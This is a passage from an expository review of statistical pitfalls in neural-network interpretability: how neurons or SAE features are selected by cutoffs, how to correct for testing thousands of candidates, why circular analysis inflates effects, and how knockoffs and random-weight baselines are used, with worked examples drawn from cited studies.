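Tang and colleagues tested the selected neurons by zeroing them and having GPT-4 rate the model's answers from 1 to 10. Answers to French questions scored 4.19 with the model intact, 4.22 without a random set of neurons, 2.50 without the French neurons and 2.57 without the Spanish neurons. The selected neurons are therefore important for French, but the results hardly separate French from Spanish. The score used to select neurons also depends on which languages are compared, and Tang and colleagues acknowledge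 that they could not set an absolute threshold with only one language. If they had left out Spanish, a neuron active in both languages would have looked specific to French.

The entropy rule also discards information by counting only whether an activation is positive. A neuron with activations around 1 in French and 5 in English is always active in both, so the rule treats the two languages as identical. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) compares the full distributions instead, and selects neurons whose activations in some languages barely overlap with those in the rest. This matters most for English. Tang and colleagues found only 836 English neurons in LLaMA-2 70B, compared with about 5,000 to 6,000 for each other language, and suggested that the dominant language needs fewer. In Llama-3.1-8B, the newer study found that ablating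 the entropy rule's English neurons did no measurable damage, whereas ablating its own English neurons raised perplexity on English text more than fourfold. The low English count may therefore mean that the entropy rule missed most of the English neurons.

The newer method still uses a percentile cutoff, usually 1%. As the percentage rises, ablating the selected neurons does less damage to the target languages relative to other languages.

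### Ranking by average precision

Another way to score a neuron is to sort a set of labelled texts by its activation and see whether the texts about one concept come first. Average precision measures this:

AP = (1/*R*) Σ (concept texts among the top *k*) / *k*

Here *R* is the number of texts about the concept, and the sum runs over the ranks *k* at which one of them appears. If there are three such texts and they rank first, second and fourth, the average precision is (1 + 1 + 3/4)/3, or 0.92.

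*Psychological Concept Neurons* (Harada and Hamada, 2026) applies this score to 60 statements from a personality questionnaire, 12 for each of five traits such as extraversion. Ranking the statements at random would give an average precision of about 0.25. With hundreds of thousands of neurons and only 60 statements, some neurons will score far higher by luck, and the paper does not estimate how many.

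They select the top 1,000 neurons per trait to map which layers contain them, the top 10% to measure how much the traits overlap, and the top 30% for interventions. At 30%, the five sets add up to 150% of the neurons, so some of them must overlap however distinct the traits are.

At the 10% cutoff, the sets overlap much less than independent random sets would, which Harada and Hamada interpret as evidence that the traits have largely separate neurons. But the statements for all five traits share the same 60 ranks. When the extraversion statements rank at the top for a neuron, fewer high ranks are left for the other traits, so even neurons with meaningless activations would show less overlap than independent random sets. Shuffling the trait labels among the statements and repeating the whole selection would give a fairer baseline.

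In layer 16, Harada and Hamada raised the activations of the neurons for a target trait and lowered those of the neurons for the correct one. For some traits, this changed a probe's answer to the target trait more than 80% of the time, but it almost never changed the model's own answer to that trait. Intervening on the whole network changed the model's answer to the target trait at most about half the time. They did not run the same interventions on random sets of neurons.

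The four rules set their cutoffs as follows:

| Rule | Cutoff | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Network Dissection | IoU above 0.04, with 0.5% of locations marked | Convention, with a percentile for the marks |
| Knowledge neurons | 0.2 times the highest score, on about 70% of prompts | Convention, then adjusted to give two to five neurons per fact |
| Language-specific neurons | Lowest 1% of entropies, with an activation rate in the top 5% | Percentiles |
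| Personality neurons | Top 1,000, top 10% or top 30% | A fixed number or percentile, depending on the analysis |

### One neuron, several concepts

Whatever the cutoff, the label a neuron gets depends on the texts or images it was tested on. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) examined the sentences that most strongly activate neuron 221 in BERT's last layer. Among questions from Quora, these sentences were about the meaning of songs. Among passages from Wikipedia, they described events and began with a date. In novels, they described someone taking an object out of a pocket, coat or briefcase. A researcher who used only one of these corpora would have found a clear and apparently well-supported label for the neuron.

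Bolukbasi and colleagues had pairs of annotators look for patterns in sets of ten sentences, without knowing whether a set contained the sentences that most activated a neuron or random ones. Both annotators found a pattern for 80% of neurons and 14% of random sets, so most of the patterns were real. But they also found one for 82% of random directions, which are arbitrary mixtures of neurons. A clear pattern is therefore weak evidence that a particular neuron represents something. Across four corpora, the average neuron had 2.5 different patterns.

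This seems to conflict with the 80% drop that Bau and colleagues found after replacing neurons with random mixtures. But the studies used different networks and different criteria. Network Dissection requires a match with a fixed list of concepts, while the annotators could name any pattern they noticed, so a random direction had many more ways to meet their criterion.

Bolukbasi and colleagues trace the illusion partly to how BERT arranges sentences. Similar sentences have similar activations, and each corpus occupies its own region of the activation space. The most extreme sentences in any direction therefore tend to come from one cluster of similar sentences, and that cluster differs between corpora. A rule such as "the top ten sentences" hides this because it returns ten sentences whatever their activations. In 62% of comparisons between two corpora, the ranges of a neuron's ten highest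 activations did not overlap.

Some neurons track the same thing across datasets. Bolukbasi and colleagues divided each of four corpora into five groups by a neuron's activation and checked whether a given word's frequency rose or fell steadily from group to group. Within a single corpus, 23–30% of neuron-word combinations showed such a trend, compared with 1.7% expected by chance. Only 1.9% showed one in all four corpora. That is far more than chance would produce across four corpora, but more than nine out of ten trends found in one corpus still failed to hold in all of them. Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend testing on several datasets, which for a cutoff means requiring a neuron to pass on each one.

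### Stable across cutoffs

Researchers who have no principled cutoff often try several and check that their conclusion stays the same. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Component-Level Lesioning of Language Models Reveals Clinically Aligned Aphasia Phenotypes*, took this approach to study aphasia, the loss of language after brain damage. They trained language models on transcripts of people with Broca's aphasia (halting, ungrammatical speech) or Wernicke's aphasia (fluent speech with little meaning). They then ranked each model's units by how strongly they contributed to this training. The units are neurons in one model and 1,024 larger blocks called experts in the other.

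Wang, Zheng and colleagues selected the top 0.5%, 1%, 2%, 3%, 5% and 10% of units. For each selection, they calculated a profile of the units' average importance for different kinds of grammar test. The profiles for cutoffs from 1% to 5% had a rank correlation above 0.85 with the 2% profile. They used the 2% cutoff from then on.

Much of this agreement is guaranteed because the selections are nested, so the top 3% contains all of the top 2%. Even if the units' importance for each grammar test were pure noise, the average over *n* units would have an expected correlation of about √(*n*/*m*) with the average over a larger set of *m* units that includes them. For the 2% selection, that gives 0.71 with the top 1%, 0.82 with the top 3% and 0.63 with the top 5%. The reported correlations are higher, so the profiles are not just noise, but 0.85 is weaker evidence of agreement than it would be if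 the selections did not overlap.

Even a perfect correlation would show only that the choice of percentage hardly matters. If the ranking favours units with large weights, it will do so at every cutoff, so the results will be consistent but wrong. In the model without experts, the profiles for Broca's and Wernicke's aphasia were very similar, so they may reflect training on any transcribed speech. Repeating the procedure with transcripts of healthy speakers, rather than trying more closely spaced percentages, would test this.

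Ablation provides separate evidence. Disabling the selected units lowered the models' scores on a text version of a clinical aphasia test more than disabling the same number of random units did, though that lowered scores too. The clinical cutoff for aphasia is 93.8 out of 100, and the undamaged models scored between 93.97 and 94.82, so a loss of about one point was enough for a diagnosis.

### The calibrated concept profile

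In *Calibrated concept profiles*, Wilam (2026) tries to give neuron scores a unit and a null baseline. The concepts are 188 elements of Python, such as the "for" loop, and the model is OpenCoder-1.5B.

The first step is to define the population of prompts used as stimuli. A program writes the prompts, starting from eight basic forms of each element. It varies the names, nesting, length and surrounding code at the rates observed in 253,398 Python files, and logs every choice. People who write prompts by hand fix these factors without meaning to, and sampling real code leaves them uncontrolled. Defining the population lets other researchers see exactly which prompts a score applies to and draw a new sample.

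The second step removes the effect of the word "for" itself. Set A has 720 prompts that contain a "for" loop, and Set B has 720 that contain "for" in another role, usually in a comment, a string or a name. A neuron that responds only to the word responds to both sets, so subtracting one set's average from the other's cancels that response. Control tasks serve a similar purpose for probes.

The third step gives the difference a unit. A neuron whose activation normally varies by tens can differ by 5 between the sets without this meaning much. Wilam therefore measures each neuron's mean μ and standard deviation σ on ordinary code (set C), separately for 20 kinds of position, which combine the type of symbol with how far into the prompt it comes. With *x* as the activation at the first token (word or piece of a word) of the element, the score is

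score = average over A of (*x* − μ)/σ − average over B of (*x* − μ)/σ

If σ is 0.5 and the averages of *x* are 3 and 1, the score is 4. If σ is 10 and the averages are 30 and 25, the score is 0.5. The profile is the list of scores for all 147,456 neurons.

The fourth step measures the noise. Wilam generates the prompts twice, with the same basic forms and new surroundings, and computes the distance between the two profiles:

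*d* = √(2(1 − cos))

The cosine is 1 if the two profiles are proportional. Its median was 0.986, which makes *d* about 0.17. Wilam expresses any other difference, such as a change during training, as a multiple of *d*. Both draws share the same eight forms, so *d* doesn't include the variation from choosing other forms. Wilam therefore resamples the forms to get confidence intervals.

Finally, two null baselines test whether the profile could be an artefact. The scrambled null shuffles the labels A and B among the prompts. The split-half null compares two halves of the same set, which differ only by chance. The real profile must exceed the 95th percentile of each null. This test requires activations from individual prompts, so Wilam could run it on only 31 elements, all of which passed. The real profile was typically 10.7 times the scrambled threshold and 12.8 times the split-half threshold,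 and always at least 6 times both.

These nulls show that the model responds to the element, but not which neurons belong to it. Wilam selects those neurons with another percentile cutoff, taking the 5% with the highest scores (7,373 neurons), which it calls carriers. For the "for" loop, the carriers from the two draws overlap by 87%, compared with 5% for random sets. The list is less stable when other choices change. With coarser kinds of position, the median overlap with the original carriers was between 73% and 87%. Changing the mix of surrounding code moved the profile by a median of 2.34 times *d*.

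The profile can also distinguish two uses of the same word. The carriers of "for" in a loop and "for" in a comprehension (a compact way of building a list) overlap by about 25%. A linear probe separates these uses almost perfectly from the first trained checkpoint, so its accuracy is a poor measure of how much they have in common.

To test whether the carriers matter, Wilam zeroed them and measured the model's loss at positions where the grammar determines the next token. Only 16 elements have such positions. The loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability of the right token, so a rise of 0.40 means that the probability falls by about a third. The table compares the carriers with random sets of the same size at three points in training:

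| Tokens seen in training | Median rise in loss beyond the random average | Elements whose carriers did more damage than all 320 random sets |
|---|---|---|
| 4.19 billion | 0.06 | 2 of 16 |
| 83.9 billion | 0.25 | 8 of 16 |
| 2,034 billion | 0.40 | 8 of 16 |

The 2, 8 and 8 elements all remain significant after a Holm correction for testing 16 elements, which requires the smallest p-value to be at most 0.05/16, or 0.003125. With 320 random sets, the smallest possible p-value is 1/321, or 0.003115, so the experiment used only one more random set than the minimum needed for any element to be significant after the correction.

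The random results had a long tail because a few sets did enormous damage, probably by including neurons that the whole network depends on. As Wilam drew more sets, the standard deviation kept growing, so it could not serve as a unit for the carriers' effect. Ranking the carriers among the random sets avoids this problem, but the long tail also makes it hard for carriers to do more damage than every random set. The elements that failed may therefore still have carriers that matter. Wilam's main claim is about all 16 elements together. At the two later points, the carriers of 14 of them did more damage than the average random set (p = 0.002).

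The random sets match the carriers only in number. The carriers of the "for" loop are concentrated among neurons that also carry many other elements, so zeroing the carriers of a different element would be a harder comparison, like the one Han and colleagues made between domains.

A worse scoring rule can also produce a larger ablation effect. When Wilam ignored the kind of position and used a single mean and standard deviation per neuron, the median effect at the end of training rose from 0.40 to 0.73. This cruder score also selects neurons whose activations are large only because of the position in the prompt, and zeroing large activations does more damage.

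The results come from one model and one programming language, with one position read per prompt and a median prompt length of 55 tokens. For eight elements, including "for" and "with", sets A and B also differ in the other code they contain, so the profiles partly measure that code. Correcting this for "with" produced a set of carriers that overlapped the original by only 77%. Python is an unusually easy case because a parser can determine whether a prompt contains a "for" loop. For a concept such as honesty, researchers would first have to agree on what counts as an instance and what counts as the same words without it.

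## False positives from testing thousands of candidates

Researchers looking for the neurons that represent a concept usually test every neuron in the network. With so many tests, a cutoff that rarely lets through any given unrelated neuron can still produce a list made up mostly of false positives.

Suppose that 100 of a network's 10,000 neurons carry a concept, and a researcher keeps every neuron with a p-value below 0.05. The test has 80% power, so it detects 80 of the 100 neurons that carry the concept. It also passes 5% of the other 9,900, which adds 495 false positives. Of the 575 neurons on the list, 86% don't carry the concept.

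This percentage depends on how many neurons carry the concept. If 1,000 did, the same test would flag 800 of them along with 450 others, and 36% of the list would be wrong. If only ten did, 98% would be wrong. Researchers rarely know this number in advance, so they can't work out from a p-value cutoff alone how much of the list is wrong.

### The dead salmon

Neuroscientists had this problem with functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks blood oxygen as a sign of brain activity. They divide the brain into tens of thousands of small cubes, called voxels, and test each one. In *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon* (2009), Bennett, Baird and colleagues scanned a dead salmon while showing it photographs of people in social situations and asking it what the people were feeling. Of the 8,064 voxels they tested at a cutoff of 0.001,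 16 were significant, including a cluster in the salmon's brain cavity.

Chance alone would produce about eight significant voxels. The analysis also smoothed the images, which makes neighbouring voxels alike, so false positives tend to cluster and their number varies widely. When Bennett and colleagues corrected for the number of tests, no voxels remained significant, even when they relaxed the permitted error rate to 25%.

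In the journal article that followed, Bennett and colleagues counted how many fMRI studies made such a correction. In *NeuroImage*, 193 of 260 studies from 2008 did, but at one conference poster session only 9 of 42 did. Many of the others relied on a stricter cutoff and a minimum cluster size. Researchers used the same values for 15,000 voxels as for 45,000, although false positives increase with the number of tests.

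The dead salmon scan is a good analogy for testing thousands of neurons at a threshold of 0.05 and interpreting whatever passes. But a network produces the same activations every time it processes the same prompt, so chance enters mainly through the choice of prompts, and adding prompts is much easier than scanning more brains. Correcting for multiple comparisons also removed all the apparent responses in the salmon, whereas many neurons in a trained network really do respond differently to almost any two groups of texts, often for reasons unrelated to the concept. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) adds that some effects are large compared with chance but not compared with the effects in a network with random weights.

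### Correcting for the number of tests

The Bonferroni correction divides the significance cutoff by the number of tests. For 10,000 neurons, a cutoff of 0.05 becomes 0.000005, which keeps the chance of any false positives at or below 5%. Shi and colleagues use this correction when they test a circuit's edges.

The Bonferroni correction misses more of the concept neurons. If measured effects follow a normal distribution, 80% power at a two-sided cutoff of 0.05 means the true effect is 2.8 standard errors from zero. The Bonferroni cutoff requires a measured effect of about 4.6 standard errors, which only about four of the 100 concept neurons would reach.

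The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure controls the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of reported findings that are false. The researcher sorts the *m* p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest *k* for which

*p*(*k*) ≤ *k* · *q* / *m*

and keeps the first *k* neurons. Here *p*(*k*) is the *k*th smallest p-value and *q* is the target rate. At a cutoff of *t*, at most about *m* · *t* irrelevant neurons should pass, so *m* · *t*/*k* estimates what share of the *k* selected neurons are false. The rule makes the list as long as it can while keeping this estimate at or below *q*.

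With a target of 10%, the procedure would typically keep about 20 neurons in the example. The cutoff for the twentieth is 20 × 0.1/10,000, or 0.0002, and about 18 concept neurons and two others would have p-values below that. The table gives the average numbers for each rule, and what would happen with four times as many prompts, which would halve the standard errors:

| Rule | Concept neurons found | Others found | Concept neurons found, 4× prompts | Others found, 4× prompts |
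|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction, cutoff 0.05 | 80 | 495 | 100 | 495 |
| Benjamini–Hochberg at 10% | 18 | 2 | 99 | 11 |
| Bonferroni at 5% | 4 | 0.05 | 85 | 0.05 |

With more prompts, both corrections miss far fewer neurons that represent the concept, but the uncorrected test still produces 495 false positives. Researchers who calculate p-values by shuffling labels need at least 199,999 shuffles per neuron to reach the Bonferroni cutoff.

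Neurons often respond to the same things, so their tests are not independent. Bonferroni is still valid, though Bennett and colleagues note that it can be needlessly strict when neighbouring measurements are correlated. Benjamini–Hochberg requires any dependence to be positive, which roughly means that tests tend to err in the same direction. The Benjamini–Yekutieli variant drops this requirement, but its cutoffs are about ten times stricter with 10,000 tests.

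The choice of correction may not matter if the real effects are large. *The Tangled Web They Weave* (2026), which tests groups of linked units in neural representations, compared four corrections and got nearly the same groups from each. The p-values of the accepted and rejected candidates were several orders of magnitude apart, and all four cutoffs fell in the gap.

*Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* shows how a finding can pass a strict correction and still mislead. The study gave GPT-2 small 300 prompts like the one about Mary and John, and tested which of 24,576 SAE features activated differently when the model got the name wrong. 146 features passed the Holm–Bonferroni correction, which is slightly less strict than Bonferroni but gives the same guarantee. The strongest was on average 56 times more active on failures. It was labelled "cryptographic keys" and was almost inactive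 except on prompts where someone handed over "the keys". GPT-2 small failed 42 of those 45 prompts and only 19 of the other 255.

The association was real, but ablating the feature did not improve the model's accuracy, as it got three of the 45 prompts right before the ablation and two after it. In four repetitions with newly generated prompts, a different feature ranked first each time, although the model still failed at least 75% of the prompts about keys. Without those prompts, only five features remained significant after correction, partly because there were just 19 failures left to analyse. Correcting for 24,576 tests guards against chance associations, but not against associations produced by a confounding word in the prompts.

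### Selecting and measuring on the same data

Even when a selected neuron does carry the concept, its measured effect is probably an overestimate. In the example, the true effect is 2.8 standard errors, but a neuron passes Bonferroni only if its measured effect is at least 4.6. Every concept neuron that passes therefore appears at least 60% stronger than it is. A stricter cutoff reduces false positives but increases this overestimate.

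This problem was at the centre of a dispute in neuroscience. In *Puzzlingly High Correlations in fMRI Studies of Emotion, Personality, and Social Cognition* (originally titled "Voodoo Correlations in Social Neuroscience"), Vul, Harris and colleagues (2009) noticed that some published correlations between brain activity and personality seemed too high to be possible. A measure that gives different results on different days cannot correlate perfectly with anything. With typical reliabilities of 0.8 for personality tests and 0.7 for fMRI, the highest correlation to expect is √(0.8 × 0.7), or about 0.75, but one study reported 0.96.

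Vul and colleagues asked the researchers behind 55 articles how they had calculated correlations between brain activity and personality measures. Researchers for 53 of the articles replied, and in 28 of those they had selected voxels because they correlated with the personality measure, then reported the correlation in those voxels from the same data. Vul and colleagues simulated this procedure on pure noise, using ten people and 10,000 voxels, and selected the voxels with a positive correlation at p < 0.01. A correlation has to be above about 0.7 to pass with so few people. About 100 voxels will pass by luck, so the procedure produces a very high correlation where none exists.

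Critics disputed what this implied. *Correlations in Social Neuroscience Aren't Voodoo* (2009) argues that testing the whole brain is a valid way to identify regions with a reliable correlation, and that the survey asked only how researchers described their data afterwards. *Big Correlations in Little Studies* (2009) agrees that the correlations were grossly inflated, but attributes this mainly to small samples combined with strict cutoffs. These positions are largely compatible, because a properly corrected test can establish that a correlation exists even though its size in the selected voxels is inflated, especially when the sample is small. Similarly, an interpretability researcher can use the same prompts to find a head and to show that it has some effect, but should not also use them to report how large the effect is.

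Splitting the data after selecting candidates doesn't prevent false positives. In *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience*, Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues selected voxels using all the runs of an experiment, then trained a classifier on the odd-numbered runs and tested it on the even-numbered ones. The classifier appeared to identify both the kind of object a person was looking at and the task they were doing, with over 90% accuracy. The same procedure did equally well on random numbers. When they selected the voxels without using the test runs, accuracy on the random numbers fell to chance. On the real data, it fell to chance for the task but stayed at about 75% for the object. A researcher who selects neurons using every prompt and then sets some prompts aside to test a probe makes the same mistake.

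Selection can also create a false difference between two conditions. In another simulation, a brain region was equally active in conditions A and B and inactive in condition D. Kriegeskorte and colleagues selected voxels that were more active in A than in D, then tested whether they were more active in A than in B. The difference was significant at the 0.05 level in 20 of 100 simulations. Similarly, neurons selected for responding more to French than to English will tend to appear to respond more to French than to Spanish on the texts used to select them, even if they respond equally to both.

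Choosing the cutoff after seeing the results also raises the false positive rate. Suppose a ranking of neurons is meaningless, and a researcher ablates the top 0.5%, 1%, 2%, 5% and 10% and reports whichever cutoff gives the smallest p-value. If the five tests were independent, at least one p-value would fall below 0.05 about 23% of the time. The real figure is lower because the sets overlap, but it is still above 5%. Bennett and colleagues describe a similar problem in fMRI research, where some researchers chose which comparisons to correct based on the results. A researcher can avoid these extra false positives by fixing the cutoff in advance, choosing it on separate data, or repeating the whole procedure, including the choice of cutoff, on shuffled labels.

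*Copying Before Suppression* (2026), a study of how language models learn to handle repeated names, selects attention heads on one set of prompts and then fixes the list. It uses a second set to calculate the replacement activations for the ablation and a third to measure the effect. The sets also have different names and sentence templates. Otherwise, the held-out prompts could be near-copies of the ones used for selection.

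Held-out data give an unbiased estimate of the effect, but testing many neurons on them still requires correction for multiple comparisons. If the researcher in the example retests all 575 neurons on new prompts, again with a cutoff of 0.05, about 64 concept neurons and 25 others will pass. That is a large improvement, but 28% of the neurons that pass will still be false positives.

### Knockoffs

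Knockoffs are another way to control the false discovery rate, and they don't require p-values. *Controlling the false discovery rate via knockoffs* (2014) describes the original method. The version that researchers have applied to SAE features works as follows:

1. For each feature, generate an artificial copy, called its knockoff, without using the labels. The knockoff must relate to the other features exactly as the original does, so that swapping the two would leave the joint distribution of all the features and knockoffs unchanged.
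2. Train one classifier to predict the label from all the features and knockoffs together.
3. Compare each feature with its knockoff by calculating *W* = |weight of the feature| − |weight of the knockoff|.
4. Select the features for which *W* is at least τ, where τ is the smallest *t* that satisfies

(1 + number of features with *W* ≤ −*t*) / (number of features with *W* ≥ *t*) ≤ *q*

A good knockoff must keep a feature's connections to other features, and shuffling the feature's values would break them. Suppose that feature B predicts whether a film review is positive, and feature A adds nothing but is usually active when B is. The classifier may give A some weight because of B. A shuffled copy of A would have no connection to B, so A would probably score higher than the copy. A proper knockoff would keep the connection, so A would have no such advantage.

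If a feature adds nothing, its *W* is as likely to be negative as positive, so the number of features at or below −*t* estimates how many useless ones are at or above *t*. *Deep Knockoffs* (2018) describes the numerator as a conservative estimate of the number of false positives. Because of the added 1, a target of 10% always results in selecting either no features or at least ten.

*Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (Enkhbayar, 2025) applied this method to an SAE with 32,768 features, trained on one layer of the language model Pythia-70M. It used 4,096 sentences from film reviews, labelled positive or negative. Estimating how the features relate to each other requires more sentences than features, so Enkhbayar tested only the 512 features with the highest average activation. Selecting them without using the labels avoids biasing the test, but leaves 98% of the features untested.

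At a target of 10%, the cutoff was 0.158 and 129 features passed. The formula implies that at most 11 features had a *W* of −0.158 or lower, since (1 + 11)/129 is 9.3% and a twelfth would raise it to 10.1%.

According to the paper, researchers can report that "at most 10% of our 129 discoveries are false positives". But the false discovery rate is an average over many repetitions, so any one list can contain more than 10% false positives. The study used a single random seed, and a new draw of knockoffs would probably change the list.

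The paper also reports that the average *W* of the selected features is 5.4 times the average size of *W* among the rest. Since it selected the features for their high *W*, this ratio would be well above 1 even without any signal. Taking the top quarter of normally distributed noise gives about 2. Likewise, the classifier's reported accuracy of 77.4% was measured on the sentences it was trained on.

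### Whether the guarantee applies to SAE features

The guarantee requires the knockoffs to match the distribution of the features. Enkhbayar generated them as if the features followed a joint normal distribution, but SAE features are never negative and are often exactly zero. The third-strongest feature was active on only 5.2% of the sentences, while a normally distributed knockoff of it would almost never be exactly zero and would often be negative, so swapping the two would clearly change the data. Enkhbayar says in one place that the guarantee does not assume normality, although the paper's abstract acknowledges the normal approximation.

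It is uncertain how much errors in modelling the features affect the knockoff method. Barber, Candès and Samworth (2018), in *Robust inference with knockoffs*, prove that the false discovery rate rises in proportion to the error in modelling each feature given the others, so small errors do little harm. Roquero Gimenez, Ghorbani and Zou (2018), in *Knockoffs for the Mass*, show that control of the false discovery rate can fail even in simple settings when the model of the features is too crude.

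Some evidence also suggests that normal knockoffs can still work when the features aren't normally distributed. *ARK* (2023) used them on simulated features with more extreme values than a normal distribution has, and the false discovery rate exceeded its target only slightly in the worst case. *Asymptotic FDR Control with Model-X Knockoffs* (2025) identifies conditions under which an approximate model still controls the rate in large samples. But the features in the *ARK* simulation had a smooth, symmetric distribution, which is much closer to normal than a feature that is zero 95% of the time. A direct check would be to keep the real SAE activations, generate artificial labels that depend on a known subset of features, and count how many other features the method selects.

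Even with perfect knockoffs, a selected feature is only associated with the label. The labels in this study are human judgements of the reviews, and the study did not require Pythia-70M to classify them. The result therefore shows that the model's activations contain information about sentiment, not that the model uses it. Enkhbayar acknowledges that the association need not be causal and suggests combining knockoffs with interventions.

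The study also concludes that the 75% of features it did not select are noise or spurious correlations, which does not follow. The method tests whether a feature adds information beyond all the others. If two features always have the same activation, neither adds anything to the other, so the method treats both as useless no matter how well they predict sentiment. A feature can also miss the cutoff because its effect is small, or because its knockoff resembles it so closely that the classifier gives them similar weights.

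Some of the rejected features appear to carry information about sentiment, because their average *W* in the study was positive, at 0.011. If none did and the knockoffs were valid, positive and negative values would have been equally common before the selection, and removing those above 0.158 should have left a negative average.

Enkhbayar describes the features with the most negative *W*, which reached −0.445, as actively misleading. But under the method's assumptions, useless features have a negative *W* about half the time, and the method uses these values to estimate the number of false positives.

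## Networks with random weights as a baseline

A probe can beat chance even on an untrained network. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* shows this with a copy of BERT whose weights are all random. The researchers ran 300 sentences from film reviews through it and averaged the activations over each sentence. Several of the main directions in which these averages varied were correlated with whether the review was positive, and a simple probe could predict whether it was positive better than chance.

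Positive and negative reviews use different words, and a network with random weights still turns different words into different activations. Its neurons can therefore distinguish positive reviews from negative ones without having learned anything about sentiment. Because this difference is not due to chance, a stricter correction for multiple tests does not reliably remove it. The remedy is to run the whole method again on the same architecture with randomized weights, and to require the trained network to score higher.

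### The test

The random-weights baseline became well known through saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that matter most to an image classifier's answer. In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues replaced a classifier's weights with random ones and checked whether the maps changed. A map that looks much the same without the learned weights can't explain what the classifier learned. Two popular methods, guided backpropagation and deconvolution, failed this check, as *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) recounts.

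*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* turns the comparison into a Monte Carlo test, which estimates the null distribution from random draws. The researcher chooses a score, such as a probe's accuracy or a circuit's faithfulness, and calculates it for the trained network and for *B* random networks. The p-value has the same form as the one for random sets of neurons:

p = (1 + number of null scores at least as high as the trained network's) / (*B* + 1)

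If three of 100 random networks match or beat the trained one, the p-value is 4/101, or about 0.04. The smallest possible p-value is 0.048 with 20 random networks and 0.0099 with 100. The test is valid for any number of random networks *B*, meaning that a network no different from the random ones would get a p-value of 0.05 or less at most 5% of the time.

Each random network must go through every step the trained one did, including any search for the best layer or neuron. Testing 24,576 SAE features separately with a Bonferroni correction would take at least 491,519 random networks. A researcher needs far fewer if they record only the highest score from each random network. If at most four of 100 random networks contain any feature that scores as high as the candidate, p is below 0.05, however many features the researcher searched.

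### Sentiment, parts of speech and geography

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* applies the test to three probing tasks, with 100 random networks for each.

For sentiment, the researchers trained a linear probe on each layer of BERT, using 1,000 sentences from film reviews. Every layer did far better than guessing, but none did significantly better than the random networks. At the usual cutoff of 0.05, this means at least five of the 100 random networks matched or beat BERT at each layer. BERT's advantage grew in the later layers, so a larger sample of sentences might have shown a significant difference.

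For parts of speech, they used 500 sentences and compared the probes with both the random networks and a rule that always guesses the most common tag. Only BERT's middle layers did significantly better than the random networks, and by a much smaller margin than they beat the simple rule. They warn against concluding that the other layers lack part-of-speech information. A word's identity is often enough to predict its tag, as Hewitt and Liang's control tasks showed, and random layers preserve much of that identity.

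The third task was to predict the latitude and longitude of places from Pythia-160M's activations on their names. The researchers kept the trained word embeddings and randomised only the layers after them. A probe on the embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variation in the coordinates (an R² of about 0.45). After the last random layer, R² fell to about 0.38. In the trained network's final layers, R² was about 25 standard deviations above the average for the randomised networks.

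A lead of 25 standard deviations over the random networks is highly statistically significant, but it doesn't show how much the model has learned about geography. If the random networks' scores had a standard deviation of 0.002, that lead would be a gain of only 0.05. The p-value doesn't measure the size of the gain either. With 100 random networks, it is 0.0099 whenever the trained network beats them all, however small or large its lead.

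The paper concludes that the model learns to encode space beyond what is already in the embeddings. This conclusion requires the final layers to score higher than the embeddings themselves. Scoring higher than the random layers is not enough, because random layers make the coordinates harder to read. A trained network that passed the embeddings along unchanged would score 0.45, which is also above the random layers' 0.38.

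### Autoencoders trained on random transformers

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) used the same kind of baseline for SAEs. They trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on three kinds of randomized copy. For the first, they redrew all the weights, matching the mean and variance of each original weight matrix. The second differed only in keeping the trained embeddings. The third had Pythia's initial weights from before training. As a control, they also gave the trained model random noise instead of word embeddings, with new noise each time a word appeared.

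A language model described the texts that activated each of 100 features sampled from every SAE. It was then given examples with some words marked, and used each feature's description to judge whether the marks showed where that feature was active. If the description is good, these judgements should have a high AUROC.

In the largest Pythia model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while those for the noise control were close to chance. A cutoff on this score would reject most features of the noise control but accept many features of a large network with random weights. In the smallest models, the random versions scored noticeably lower than the trained versions.

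One possible reason is that text already has a sparse structure, which random layers preserve. Suppose that an activation is *x* = *Dz*, where *z* lists the strengths of many features, nearly all of them zero, and the columns of *D* are the features' directions. Multiplying by a random weight matrix *W* gives

*Wx* = (*WD*)*z*

After a random layer, the same few features are active with the same strengths and only their directions have changed, so an SAE could recover them from that layer too. In experiments on artificial data and word embeddings, Heap and colleagues also found signs that random layers can make activations sparser than their inputs. They leave open which explanation matters more.

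In a LessWrong discussion of these results, several commenters blamed the scoring method. Many SAE features are active on a single word, even in a random network, and "active on the word 'file'" is about the easiest description to test. One commenter quoted a control that Anthropic ran in 2023 on a one-layer model with random weights. The SAE trained on that model also had many single-word features, but the researchers could not sensibly interpret the others.

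Heap and colleagues found support for this explanation by calculating the entropy of each feature's activity across different words, which is low for single-word features. Entropy rose from layer to layer in the trained models, but in the random models it was generally lower and did not rise in the same way. High entropy alone does not show that a feature represents a learned concept, because the noise control had high entropy too. But a researcher could compare description scores only among features that are active on many different words, where a random network has less of an advantage. Heap and colleagues claim only that a high average score does not show that SAEs learn something from trained models, not that SAEs learn nothing from them.

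A control that takes less work is to test each feature against the wrong name. *SAE-Audit* (2026), which uses SAE features to check predictions about clinical trials, first scored features on passages written to fit their names. These scores did not separate SAE features from neurons or random directions. It then scored each one on passages written for a different feature's name. Accuracy was 2–4% for SAE features but 36–66% for neurons and random directions, which are active on almost any text. The original scores for neurons and random directions were therefore weak evidence that their names fitted.

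### Autoencoders with frozen parts

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) randomised parts of the SAE instead of the language model. An SAE has an encoder, which calculates how active each feature is, and a decoder, which stores the direction each feature contributes to the rebuilt activations. They trained one version with the encoder frozen at random values and another with the decoder frozen at random values. In a third version, the soft-frozen decoder, each direction could change during training but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction.

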